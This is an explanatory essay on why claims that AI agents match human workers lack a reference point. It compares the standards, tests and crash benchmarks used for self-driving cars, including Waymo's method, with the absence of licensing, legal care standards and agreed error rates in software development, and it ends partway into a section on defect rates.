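# The lack of a shared competence standard for software work, and what it means for claims about AI agents

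## What do traffic law, driving tests and crash statistics tell us about a driver?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs or using websites. A person gives the agent an instruction like "fix this fault in the billing program", and the agent takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step, sometimes for hours. Companies now sell agents for programming, office administration and running computer systems. Sellers and buyers tend to compare these products with people, saying that an agent is as good as a human at the job or needs no supervision.

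People have made the same sort of claim about self-driving cars for years, and in driving an outsider can check it. Checking requires four things. The first is a defined task, so that the machine and the person are doing the same work. The second is a minimum standard, which describes the least a person must be able to do before others trust them with that work. The third is a measure of exposure, the amount of activity over which failures occur, because ten failures in a hundred attempts is a much worse record than ten in a million. The fourth is the failure rate of a stated group of people over the same kind of activity. If nobody states the group, "human" could mean a drunk driver or a police driving instructor.

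The task in driving is to get a vehicle from one place to another on public roads, and traffic law and the licence test set the minimum standard. Researchers can combine traffic surveys of miles driven with police records of crashes to calculate, for example, how often drivers in Phoenix crash per million miles. Software work has no required licence, no agreed definition of competent performance and no accepted error rate. Driving is therefore a useful example of what a reference point looks like, and of how much people still argue once they have one.

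### Who does the driving

The best-known vocabulary for automated cars leaves all of this out. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, ready to take over |
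| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Stays in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions, with no human supervision | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs Level 4 robotaxis. General Motors' Super Cruise, which drivers can buy today, is Level 2. No Level 5 vehicle exists.

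A car's automation level depends on how its maker divided the driving between the system and the person, not on how well the car drives. A robotaxi that crashed every day would still be Level 4 as long as nobody had to sit inside and watch it.

Researchers have since built similar scales for AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade an agent's autonomy from none to full, alongside its power to affect its surroundings, the complexity of its goals and its generality. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels according to whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. That is a sensible way to set up a scale, but it means that a seller who places an agent at the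 top level has told the buyer that nobody will check each step, without saying how often the steps go wrong.

### The careful and competent driver

British criminal law judges drivers against a hypothetical competent and careful driver. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of such a driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would have been obvious to such a driver. Courts apply the standard case by case.

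The UK Parliament has now used this imagined driver in setting a standard for machines. Under its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally". Safely means to "an acceptably safe standard", and legally means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Both are judged for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass on a motorway and fail in a village. The transport secretary must publish a statement of safety principles to clarify what counts as acceptable. The principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer with the vehicles than without them. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect, and in mid-June 2026 this part of the Act was not yet in force.

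The Department for Transport (DfT) published a draft of the statement for consultation that same month as *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" the careful and competent driver and adds ten principles, including obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, keeping control of the vehicle, predicting and responding to hazards, and adapting to the weather.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulation approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. In nearly the same wording, they require such a system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules had not taken effect by early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the wait as roughly one month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft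 on 30 July, and it is considered adopted and enters into force after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. That would be the end of January 2027, and an official of the working party behind the rules also named January, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in this treaty accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for identical rules under a separate agreement without this mutual recognition.

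So the phrase is settled, or nearly. What it means is less so.

The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing automated vehicles and consulted the public on three possible safety standards. A self-driving car might have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. The average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so a car could beat it by avoiding those failings and still make turns that no careful driver would make. Never causing an accident, by contrast, is close to perfection. Everyone who responded agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Law Commissions recommended that the government publish a standard,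 but did not choose one themselves.

The government chose the "careful and competent" driver as its standard for automated vehicles. When it first proposed this, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against, and many wanted to know what the words meant. In 2025 the Department for Transport (DfT) put that question in a call for evidence. DfT's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of the 80 responses, lists the behaviour that people associated with careful and competent driving: smooth control, anticipating hazards, obeying road signs, and paying particular attention to pedestrians and cyclists. Some respondents thought the standard could have no fixed content, because it would mean different things to different people and because case law contains no absolute standard for careless driving from which to derive one for careful driving. One of the few numbers respondents gave was 1.6 seconds,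 which they said courts consider a reasonable time for a human driver to perceive something and react. The department concluded that no clear definition had emerged.

It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Testing against such a target would take far more driving data than small British pilots can produce, and any safety claim about rare failures has the same problem. Collision figures also arrive too late to help someone decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road.

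The department chose to describe behaviour instead. It assumes that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the fleet will be as safe as they are. That may well be true, but the consultation gives little evidence that good behaviour leads to few collisions. At the international level, the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that manufacturers determine the competent and careful level themselves and explain how they did so. They could compare the system with a model driver or with a list of behaviours. If other governments accept this, two manufacturers could meet the same regulation in different ways, and a regulator would have to judge each explanation on its merits.

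### What a driving test leaves out

A licence test is much more definite than the legal phrase, because it has a fixed task, a trained observer and a pass mark. In Britain the practical part takes about forty minutes on ordinary roads, and the examiner fails anyone who commits a single serious or dangerous fault, or more than fifteen minor ones.

A forty-minute driving test is a small sample, and passing it only weakly predicts how someone will drive. Respondents to the 2025 call for evidence said that a fifth of collisions involve a driver aged 17 to 24, and that new drivers become significantly safer in the months after they pass. Society accepts the licence as permission to keep learning and expects most new drivers to do so.

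Regulators have started to adapt the test to machines. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which runs British driving tests, has worked with the body that approves vehicle types to turn the examiners' assessment framework into a set of "behavioural competencies" for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first in commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, used a higher standard when working out how to assess automated lane keeping, in which a car holds its lane without the driver's help. Its careful and competent driver is someone who drives well enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners. This definition specifies how good the driver must be, which the British phrase leaves open, by referring to real people whose driving could be tested.

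People disagree about whether any test of this kind suits a machine. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, objects that a human driving test assumes human maturity. An examiner who watches a seventeen-year-old turn at a junction doesn't also check that the candidate knows a child may follow a ball into the road, or that a person in a carnival costume is still a person. The examiner can assume the candidate has learned these things in seventeen years of life, but can't assume the same of a machine that makes the same turn.

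Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, still argues that driverless cars should have to pass a test before they go on public roads. In the United States, companies can put these cars on the road without a common test. Mcity has proposed a test in two parts. The first resembles a licence test and checks basic skills in set situations. The second puts the car through simulated traffic with many of the dangerous encounters that happen only once in many thousands of miles of ordinary driving.

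Koopman's objection is a stronger argument against treating a pass as sufficient than against requiring one. Liu's second part partly answers it by testing for trouble directly, whereas the ordinary examiner assumes good sense. I don't expect it to answer the objection fully, because test designers can include only the kinds of trouble they know of, and much of what they know comes from how humans crash. Several respondents to the British call for evidence worried that automated vehicles vary less than people do and so might be "consistently wrong in certain scenarios". A fleet repeats its blind spot in every car, while a learner's blind spot endangers only the streets that learner uses. Raising the human comparison to examiner level, as the Dutch do, doesn't address this, because an examiner's skills are still human.

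### How Waymo builds a human benchmark

Crash statistics record what happens on the road, which avoids the question of what a driver understands. Compiling them is harder than it sounds, and Waymo's method shows how many choices go into a single figure for "the human driver".

To get a crash rate for comparison, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes in the places where its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. It keeps only crashes involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses, which excludes freeways for this comparison. It then divides the number of crashes by official estimates of the miles passenger vehicles travel on those kinds of road.

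That rate is too low because people don't report every crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries are never reported to the police. Correcting for this raises a recorded rate of 2 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.9 (2 ÷ 0.68). Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes but not for crashes that set off an airbag, for which no estimate of underreporting exists.

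A fair comparison also has to account for location, because robotaxis spend much of their time in crowded districts, which have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 on the outskirts, and drive 30% of their miles in the centre. Their overall rate is 3.2. If robotaxis drive 80% of their miles in the centre, they should be compared with people who do the same, whose rate would be 5.2. Waymo reweights its benchmark in this way, according to where its own cars drive.

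Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo can only count how often its own cars are in a crash, so it has to compare them with the crashed-vehicle rate. Compared with the crash rate, a fleet that drove exactly as people do would look nearly twice as dangerous.

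Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, including minor ones. Waymo takes the injury crashes from those public reports and leaves out those where its car made no contact or was stopped in a parking space, since police data would not count such a car either.

Waymo's early comparison covered 7.1 million driverless miles. Its cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.78 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 85%. Over that distance, Waymo had about three crashes, and human drivers would have had about 20. Two more Waymo crashes would have lowered the reduction to around 75%, so the early result was large but uncertain.

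Waymo's lower crash rate has persisted. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At the human rate, those miles would have produced about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 180. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower.

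The human benchmark rose by just over a third between the two comparisons, from 2.78 to 3.77, but this need not mean that people drove worse. Waymo had added cities and started to weight the benchmark by location, and both change which human drivers are in the comparison. The latest benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, 3.77 would fall to about 2.6, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to roughly 74%. None of this overturns the result, but the benchmark depends on how it was constructed. The reasons for those choices can be inspected, and other reasonable choices would have given a somewhat different figure.

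The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own study of Waymo's crashes in July 2026, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes on a public road, and judged whether an ordinary person would have called the police about each of the rest. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that test, and Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reported the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix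 and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The type of crash is also evidence about the driver. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The following driver can usually prevent a rear-end crash, so we would expect a difference in driving to show mainly in the first figure.

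The same study shows what happens when a part is missing. The researchers also found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, but could not tell whether that was a good or bad record without knowing how many miles its cars had driven. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

### The average driver and the careful one

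Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, which is a lower standard than the one in British law. According to the British consultation, the average is lower because it includes people who have the skill to drive well but don't always use it, as well as people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo uses this comparison partly because it wants to know how its cars change the current number of crashes, which includes drunk drivers' crashes.

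The other reason is that nobody has the data for a better comparison. In its engineering work, Waymo uses a stricter model, an unimpaired driver with "eyes on the conflict", to judge how its system should avoid a particular collision. Police may record that a driver in a crash had been drinking, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so Waymo cannot turn this model into a crash rate.

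Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the local average, so careful and competent drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as the average driver to beat it. Even careful drivers get hit by other people, which limits how low their injury rate can go. I think Waymo's cars probably meet the careful and competent standard on the roads where they now run, but I am inferring this from the size of the gap. A car 20% safer than average would leave the question open. Insurance data also supports the inference. A study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, cited in the British consultation, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, has also worked with Waymo on a comparison with people driving the newest cars, who are safer than drivers overall.

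Waymo determines whether its cars are safe enough before release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. It does not offer its crash record as proof of safety, and that record can exist only after the cars have driven the miles.

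## Why do software developers need no licence, and what standard do courts hold them to?

Drivers have to pass a licence test and meet a legal standard, but efforts to establish either for software developers have made little progress. Texas tried to set up a licence in 1998, and customers with bad systems have asked American courts to apply a professional standard since at least 1979. The two failures are connected, because judges have refused to treat developers as professionals partly for lack of a licence, and opponents of a licence warned that it would expose developers to lawsuits as professionals.

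### Texas and an exam that few people took

Each American state licenses its own engineers. The usual route to becoming a Professional Engineer (PE) is an accredited degree, an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years of experience, a second exam on practice, and recommendations from other engineers. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers added software to the branches of engineering it licenses. No software exam existed, so the board had licensed 44 people on their experience by May 2002. It closed that route in 2006, and for the next seven years a software engineer who wanted a licence had to pass another branch's exam.

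Texas had asked the two main computing societies what an exam should test. These were the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, part of a large international body of electrical engineers. The two societies had worked together since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. Their projects included a code of ethics and the *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SWEBOK), which describes what a trained practitioner ought to know.

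They disagreed over the Texas request. In May 1999 ACM's governing council voted to oppose licensing as "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 ACM left the joint committee, explaining in its magazine, Communications of the ACM, that the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

*Not Now, Not Like This*, published in Communications of the ACM, gives the reasoning of the advisory panel on which the council had relied. The Texas board told the panel that it wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety, but the panel thought no existing test could do that. A structural engineer who signs off a building can check the design against a building code, and no such code existed for programs. ACM also feared that the public would read a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software. A minority of the panel thought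 ACM should help anyway, since licensing was coming regardless, and some members hoped that licensing would push the field to mature.

The IEEE Computer Society carried on, and in 2002 it launched a voluntary certificate, the Certified Software Development Professional (CSDP), for people with a degree and several years of experience who passed a 180-question exam based on SWEBOK. It stopped offering the certificate after December 2014 and declared existing ones valid forever.

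IEEE-USA, the institute's American arm, also led the work on a PE exam for software, together with the Texas board and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). Wittliff (2012), then NSPE's president, made the case for the exam in *Finally, a PE Path for Software Engineers*, arguing that aircraft, banks, electrical grids, medical equipment and nuclear reactors depend on software and that a failure could do widespread harm. A guide for state boards advised that a licensed engineer with software knowledge should do the work where a software failure would put life, health or property at significant risk. Wittliff expected the exam to open a path to licensure for thousands of people.

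The software engineering PE exam was first held in April 2013. NCEES, which runs the exams for the state boards, counted 81 candidates over the first five annual sittings. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), 15 people took the software exam for the first time in April 2017, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates twice in a row, and in February 2018 its board decided to end the software exam after the April 2019 sitting. NCEES's director of exam services said it was hard to get people to take an exam when state boards weren't regulating the work. A January 2025 copy of the *Texas Administrative Code* still listed software as a branch of engineering, with no national exam marked beside it.

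In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, two Rice professors reviewed the first four years of the Texas scheme and found "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about licensing, and their graduates at Texas software companies said it was basically invisible there. Both professors had been sceptics from the start and relied on their own contacts, but the total of 44 licences in four years fits their account. Their report doesn't show whether licensing would improve software, because hardly anyone in Texas needed a licence.

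### The objections, twenty-five years on

After the 1999 vote, ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software, whose failure can injure or kill people. John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired it, and its members included a specialist in certifying aircraft software, a vice president of a company that makes implantable medical devices, and Cem Kaner, a lawyer and software tester. They concluded unanimously that PE licences would be neither practical nor effective, and the two chairs explained why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM. Some of their reasons applied only to the American licence, whose fundamentals exam covers thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, but others would apply to almost any licence for software work.

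The objection that has held up best is that the licence would not have covered most of the people it was meant for. Nearly every state exempts engineers who work for companies or the federal government, so the rule would have applied to consultants and teachers but to almost no one who writes safety-critical software. The supporters never tried to change this, and Wittliff wrote that they had no wish to tamper with the exemptions. Driving licences have no such exemption for people who drive for their employer.

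The task force also found no agreed body of knowledge for safety-critical work, which had been deliberately left out of SWEBOK. This objection is weaker today, because SWEBOK reached its fourth version in 2024 and the aviation, car and medical-device industries have their own software standards. But the task force also complained that researchers had scientifically evaluated few of the field's techniques. A longer list of topics gives examiners more to ask about, but it doesn't establish that people who use a given technique produce safer programs.

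The exam format was also a problem. NCEES had moved to multiple choice, where one answer must be demonstrably right, because candidates who lost marks on subjectively graded questions had challenged their results. The task force doubted that multiple-choice questions could test skill in safety-critical software. A computer can now mark a candidate's program by running it against a set of tests, which solves the problem for writing code to a specification. A candidate's judgment about what the specification should have said, or which failure would hurt someone, is still hard to mark objectively.

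The task force expected exams to go out of date, because the usual revision cycle took three years and most states issued licences for life. An exam written in 2023 would have covered little about supervising a coding agent (an AI agent that changes software). But this objection is weaker than it seems, because most of the CSDP exam covered slow-changing topics such as requirements, design and testing, and drivers don't retake their test when cars gain new features.

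Finally, a PE exam aims at "minimal competence". Employers wanted more developers than they could find, so the task force thought nobody would accept an exam that kept many people out, and thought an easy one would do little for safety-critical software. No one has tested this prediction, since no American state has made ordinary developers pass such an exam. The driving test is also minimal and society still finds it worth having, but it covers a fairly uniform task. Most states license people simply as a "Professional Engineer" and leave them to decide which jobs are within their competence. Someone who has built payroll systems could lawfully judge themselves ready to write software for a heart pump, and the state would step in only afterwards.

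Canada regulates software engineering more than the United States does, mostly through provincial engineering bodies that restrict the title "engineer" to people they have licensed. Several of these bodies license software engineers. Ontario requires a suitable degree, an exam on professional practice and years of engineering experience, and writing or testing code at a software company may not count towards the experience. Alberta exempted software engineers from the title rule in 2023. Across Canada, people without a licence do much the same work under the title "developer". In Britain, anyone may call themselves a software engineer, and BCS, the chartered institute for IT, offers voluntary chartered status.

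### What a court compares a developer with

If careless work harms someone, an American court will normally apply ordinary negligence and ask what a reasonable person would have done. The jury can hear evidence of what the industry usually does and still decide that the whole industry is careless. For example, if a home inspector follows the standard checklist but misses a serious defect, the jury may find that the checklist was inadequate.

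When doctors or lawyers are sued for malpractice, the jury must instead decide whether they followed the customs of their profession, as described by expert witnesses. It may not substitute its own idea of good practice. Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, calls this standard customary care and distinguishes it from reasonable care in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM.

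In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Under reasonable care, a jury could call it negligent to release an update to everyone at once, even if every rival did the same. Under customary care, an injured customer would need an expert to show that competent vendors release updates in stages, and would lose if competent vendors did not do this.

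A malpractice claim also matters because courts reject contracts that limit what a professional owes, although an ordinary service provider can use such limits (Kaner, 1996). *Computer Malpractice*, the same paper, gives an example of how a standard of care arises. A support adviser tells a caller to replace her video card when the real fault is a wrong setting. That may or may not be negligent. But if the adviser had a database containing the right answer, and most support advisers would have looked there, the caller has a standard to hold the adviser to, because the usual practice is known.

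The leading case on whether developers count as professionals is *Hosp. Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hosp* (1992), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. A hospital replaced a computer system it was unhappy with and accused the supplier of "computer malpractice" as well as breach of contract. The judge had to predict what New York's courts would do, and quoted a 1974 New York ruling that a profession has extensive formal training, a licence, a code of ethics stricter than the marketplace's, a system of discipline, and a duty to put social responsibility ahead of money. Licensing and professional codes give clients reason to trust a doctor more than they would trust a seller. The judge found that computer consultants did not meet these requirements and dismissed the malpractice claim, though part of the contract dispute could still go to a jury.

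Other courts have also rejected software malpractice claims, and Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* describes the rejection as almost universal. In *Rosenblatt & Co. v. Davidge Data Systems Corp*, the New York Appellate Division repeated that the state's courts recognise no malpractice claim against computer consultants. In *CBH Med., P.C. v Merit Sys., LLC* (2022), the New York Supreme Court applied much the same criteria to a project manager. The manager held a professional certificate, but the claim failed because the state required no licence and ran no disciplinary system. This makes it less likely that a voluntary certificate such as the CSDP would have changed a developer's legal position.

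Choi writes that every court to consider the question has refused to recognise developers as professionals, which is a slight overstatement. Kaner counted between one and five successful computer malpractice suits in the United States, depending on what one includes. In 1986 an Indiana court held programmers to the skill that well-informed members of their trade ordinarily have. In 1989 the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney lost a case about its advice on choosing a computer, and the court took the standard of care from the firm's own written guidelines. So a court can find a standard for work that requires no licence when a written one exists.

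The task force, which had also read these cases, warned that licensed software engineers would face malpractice suits and need expensive insurance, and that juries and insurers, few of whom know any engineering, would decide what good practice is. The worry is fair in a field with few clear standards, but it also means that the absence of a licence has helped keep courts from developing such standards.

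Negligence law might have set a standard of competence for developers, but most software cases end before a court considers what a reasonable developer would do. Musser (2025) explains why in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, a student note in the *New York University Law Review*. Courts do hear cases in which bad code injures someone, such as one about a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart. But under the "economic loss rule", people generally can't sue for negligence when they have lost only money, and most software failures cost only money. The rule varies by state, and where it does allow a suit, vendors' contracts usually disclaim liability and courts usually enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission has insisted on a fairly consistent set of minimum security practices when it settles cases with companies, but those settlements don't compensate the people harmed.

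Delta Air Lines' case against CrowdStrike is an exception. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights after the faulty update and put its losses at $550 million. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) reports that a Georgia judge let the airline try to prove gross negligence. The judge noted Delta's claim that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer. But this was an early ruling, and at that stage a Georgia judge may dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the contract will probably cap any damages in the single-digit millions. If Delta wins, the case may establish that a vendor should test an update on at least one machine, which is far less testing than a competent developer does.

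English law is less strict about who counts as a professional. A standard English work on professional negligence includes a chapter on IT advisers, *Computer Consultants* (Lavy and Shirazi, 2025), alongside chapters on other occupations. The usual English test, from the medical case *Bolam*, is whether a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice. The practice must also stand up to logical scrutiny, so judges have some power to reject a bad custom.

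### Choi's test of a profession

Choi thinks American courts are using the wrong list. He traces it to early twentieth-century sociologists who were trying to define what set "gentlemanly" occupations apart. Later scholars accused them of accepting the established professions' own view of their worth. The list also doesn't fit the cases well. Kaner notes that Michigan courts refused malpractice claims against nurses, though nurses need a licence. Choi points out that courts began applying malpractice law to doctors when medicine was divided and had little prestige.

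Choi starts instead from the reason courts defer to a profession's custom, and proposes three conditions for doing so. Bad outcomes must be inevitable in the work, they must come from real uncertainty in the field's knowledge, and society must need the work done even when the risk is high. Doctors lose patients and lawyers lose cases through no fault of their own, and a jury that knows the outcome will find it too easy to blame them. Electricians don't qualify, because there is little dispute about how to wire a house safely. Tiger keepers do very risky work, but they don't qualify either, because society could manage without them.

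Choi argues that software meets all three conditions. Any complex program will contain undetected faults despite careful design and testing, and once a fault is found, an outsider can easily make it look like carelessness. Under customary care, software experts would define a range of acceptable practice and a minimum level of competence. Choi thinks malpractice law should come first because it would give the field a reason to agree on its standards, whereas the ACM had assumed that the field must mature before the law could treat it as a profession.

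This explains why doctors get special treatment better than the 1974 list does. Whether it would set a useful minimum standard in software is less certain. Malpractice law accepts minority schools of thought, and a field whose experts disagree about basic methods may have a great many of them. The standard would then exclude only practices that no respectable practitioner follows. Choi also admits the danger of a "conspiracy of silence", in which members of a profession protect one another. He does not propose requiring a licence, and Sharma (2025) observes that his argument stops short of calling for professionalisation in advance.

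Musser also argues for a malpractice standard, but on different grounds. Most American proposals for software liability would make developers pay when hackers exploit a security flaw, but not when an ordinary bug does the same damage. CrowdStrike, which seems to have rushed out an untested update, would not be liable. A small Ukrainian software company whose product Russian-backed hackers used to spread the NotPetya attack in 2017 could be, though it probably could not have stopped them. Musser would instead let only customers with a contract, or something close to one, sue, and would hold developers to a malpractice-style duty towards them. This limit addresses the fear that one mistake could bankrupt a company, but it leaves everyone else without compensation, including passengers whose flights are cancelled.

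### When an AI system does the work

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) gives two reasons for not extending his argument to the people who build AI models. First, society did not yet depend on AI as it depends on software. Second, developers write conventional programs line by line in many different ways, but most modern AI systems come from similar learning methods applied to data, so experts may come to agree on how to build them properly. For the near term, Choi prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes however careful it was. American legal scholars took the same view of aviation in 1938, when flying was dangerous and few people needed it. Choi expects courts to later apply ordinary negligence where experts agree and malpractice where experts must rely on judgement.

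Coding agents complicate this because, although the model may come from a fairly uniform process, it produces conventional software, with all the uncertainty that led Choi to defend human developers. His first reason has also weakened since 2024, as companies have begun giving agents the kind of software work he calls vital.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes a form of strict liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. An injured person doesn't have to show that anybody was careless, so it doesn't matter whether an expert, a novice or a coding agent wrote the faulty code. The court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. It may presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof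 excessively difficult.

For the harms it covers, that removes the need for a competence standard. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. A company that loses a month's revenue to a billing error must still rely on its contract.

American proposals more often look at what an agent's developer did. *Operational Agency* (2026) would require the care of a prudent expert, with safeguards and human oversight as evidence of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the *Bolam* test, so a company could defend itself by showing that it followed accepted industry standards, once these exist. The "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* (2026) would require features such as a check with the user before a risky step and logs that show where an agent departed from its instructions. A court could check for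 these features fairly easily, but an agent could have all of them and still write bad code.

Custom can also change with technology. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the standard of peer professional opinion shifts as a profession adopts a tool, and that Australian regulators have penalised companies for lacking adequate automated systems. If courts did judge developers by custom, merging an agent's code without reading it might be negligent one year and acceptable a few years later because enough developers had started doing it, even if nobody had measured how often the code failed.

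When an AI system does the work of an occupation that already has a standard, a court can apply that standard. In 1985 the American tax authority ruled that whoever writes a program that does more than mechanical work on a tax return is a tax preparer, subject to the same penalties for negligence. Kaner reasoned from this and similar rulings that a company whose program offers legal or medical services could be sued for legal or medical malpractice. Software development has no such standard for a court to apply when an agent takes over a developer's work.

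The remaining approach is to compare the system's results with a person's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to judge an AI system's performance against both humans and other algorithms. Choi cites a 2017 suggestion by Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, that the maker of a self-driving car should escape liability if the car is at least twice as safe as human drivers. Waymo's cars would easily meet that standard, since their injury-crash rate is 18% of the human benchmark. To apply the same rule to a coding agent, a court would need to know how often human developers fail.

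## How often do human developers make mistakes?

Published error rates for human-written software range from one error in 420,000 lines of code to fifty in every thousand. None of these rates can yet serve as a human baseline for coding agents, as Waymo's benchmark does for robotaxis. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a stated task, and the people who produced these rates counted different things at different times.

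Defect density is the number of known defects per thousand lines of code. A developer, a tester or a scanning program can count the defects at any time from the first draft to years after release. The count leaves out defects that nobody has found.

Change failure rate is the share of software releases that cause a failure needing repair. The team that runs the software counts these failures after release, so the rate leaves out mistakes that a reviewer or a test caught, and faults that users never encounter or put up with.

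The remaining method checks whether someone later undid or repaired a change that colleagues had accepted. A code repository's history preserves reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, so an outsider can count them long afterwards. But a count of reverts misses the many bugs that disappear in ordinary later edits, and it includes working changes that developers undid because plans changed. Researchers have used this method to compare coding agents with people, while most of the older, better-known figures come from the other two methods.

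### Mistakes before testing

Watts Humphrey, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, began developing the Personal Software Process (PSP) in 1989. Developers who follow it record each defect, the phases of work in which they made and removed it, and the time they spent. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's published totals for 810 developers and 3,240 programs. They made 9,302 defects in 4,624 hours of detailed design (2.01 an hour) and 19,296 in 4,160 hours of coding (4.64 an hour, or about one every thirteen minutes). They averaged nearly nine defects per program across the two phases.

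The logs record slips that no later method could detect, including typing errors that the compiler catches a minute afterwards. According to the same article, developers readily agreed that other people make a lot of mistakes but didn't believe it of themselves until they saw their own data.

But these were course exercises, and the participants kept their own records. Defects also generally fall by a factor of five or more while people take the course, though researchers have asked how much of the fall comes from the method and how much from familiarity with the exercises. The same developer could therefore have very different baselines a few weeks apart.

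Capers Jones, who has analysed some 13,000 software projects over more than forty years, counts more than coding errors. His *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* puts the American average around 2012 at 5.00 defects per function point, a measure of what a program does for its users rather than how long it is. Only 1.75 of these come from code, with 1.25 from design, 1.00 from requirements, 0.60 from documents and 0.40 from repairs that introduced new faults. The best projects stay below 2.00, and projects that end in litigation over poor quality can exceed 7.00.

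Function points avoid a problem with counting lines of code, which *Software Quality Metrics* (Jones, 2021) lists among the "hazardous" metrics. Suppose a team writes the same feature twice. The first version takes 1,000 lines of a wordy programming language and has ten defects. The second takes 250 lines of a terse language and has five, which is half as many defects but twice as many per line.

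A different weakness of Jones's figures is that he publishes averages, not the project records, so a reader can't see how each company counted or which kinds of companies gave him access.

### What remains when the software ships

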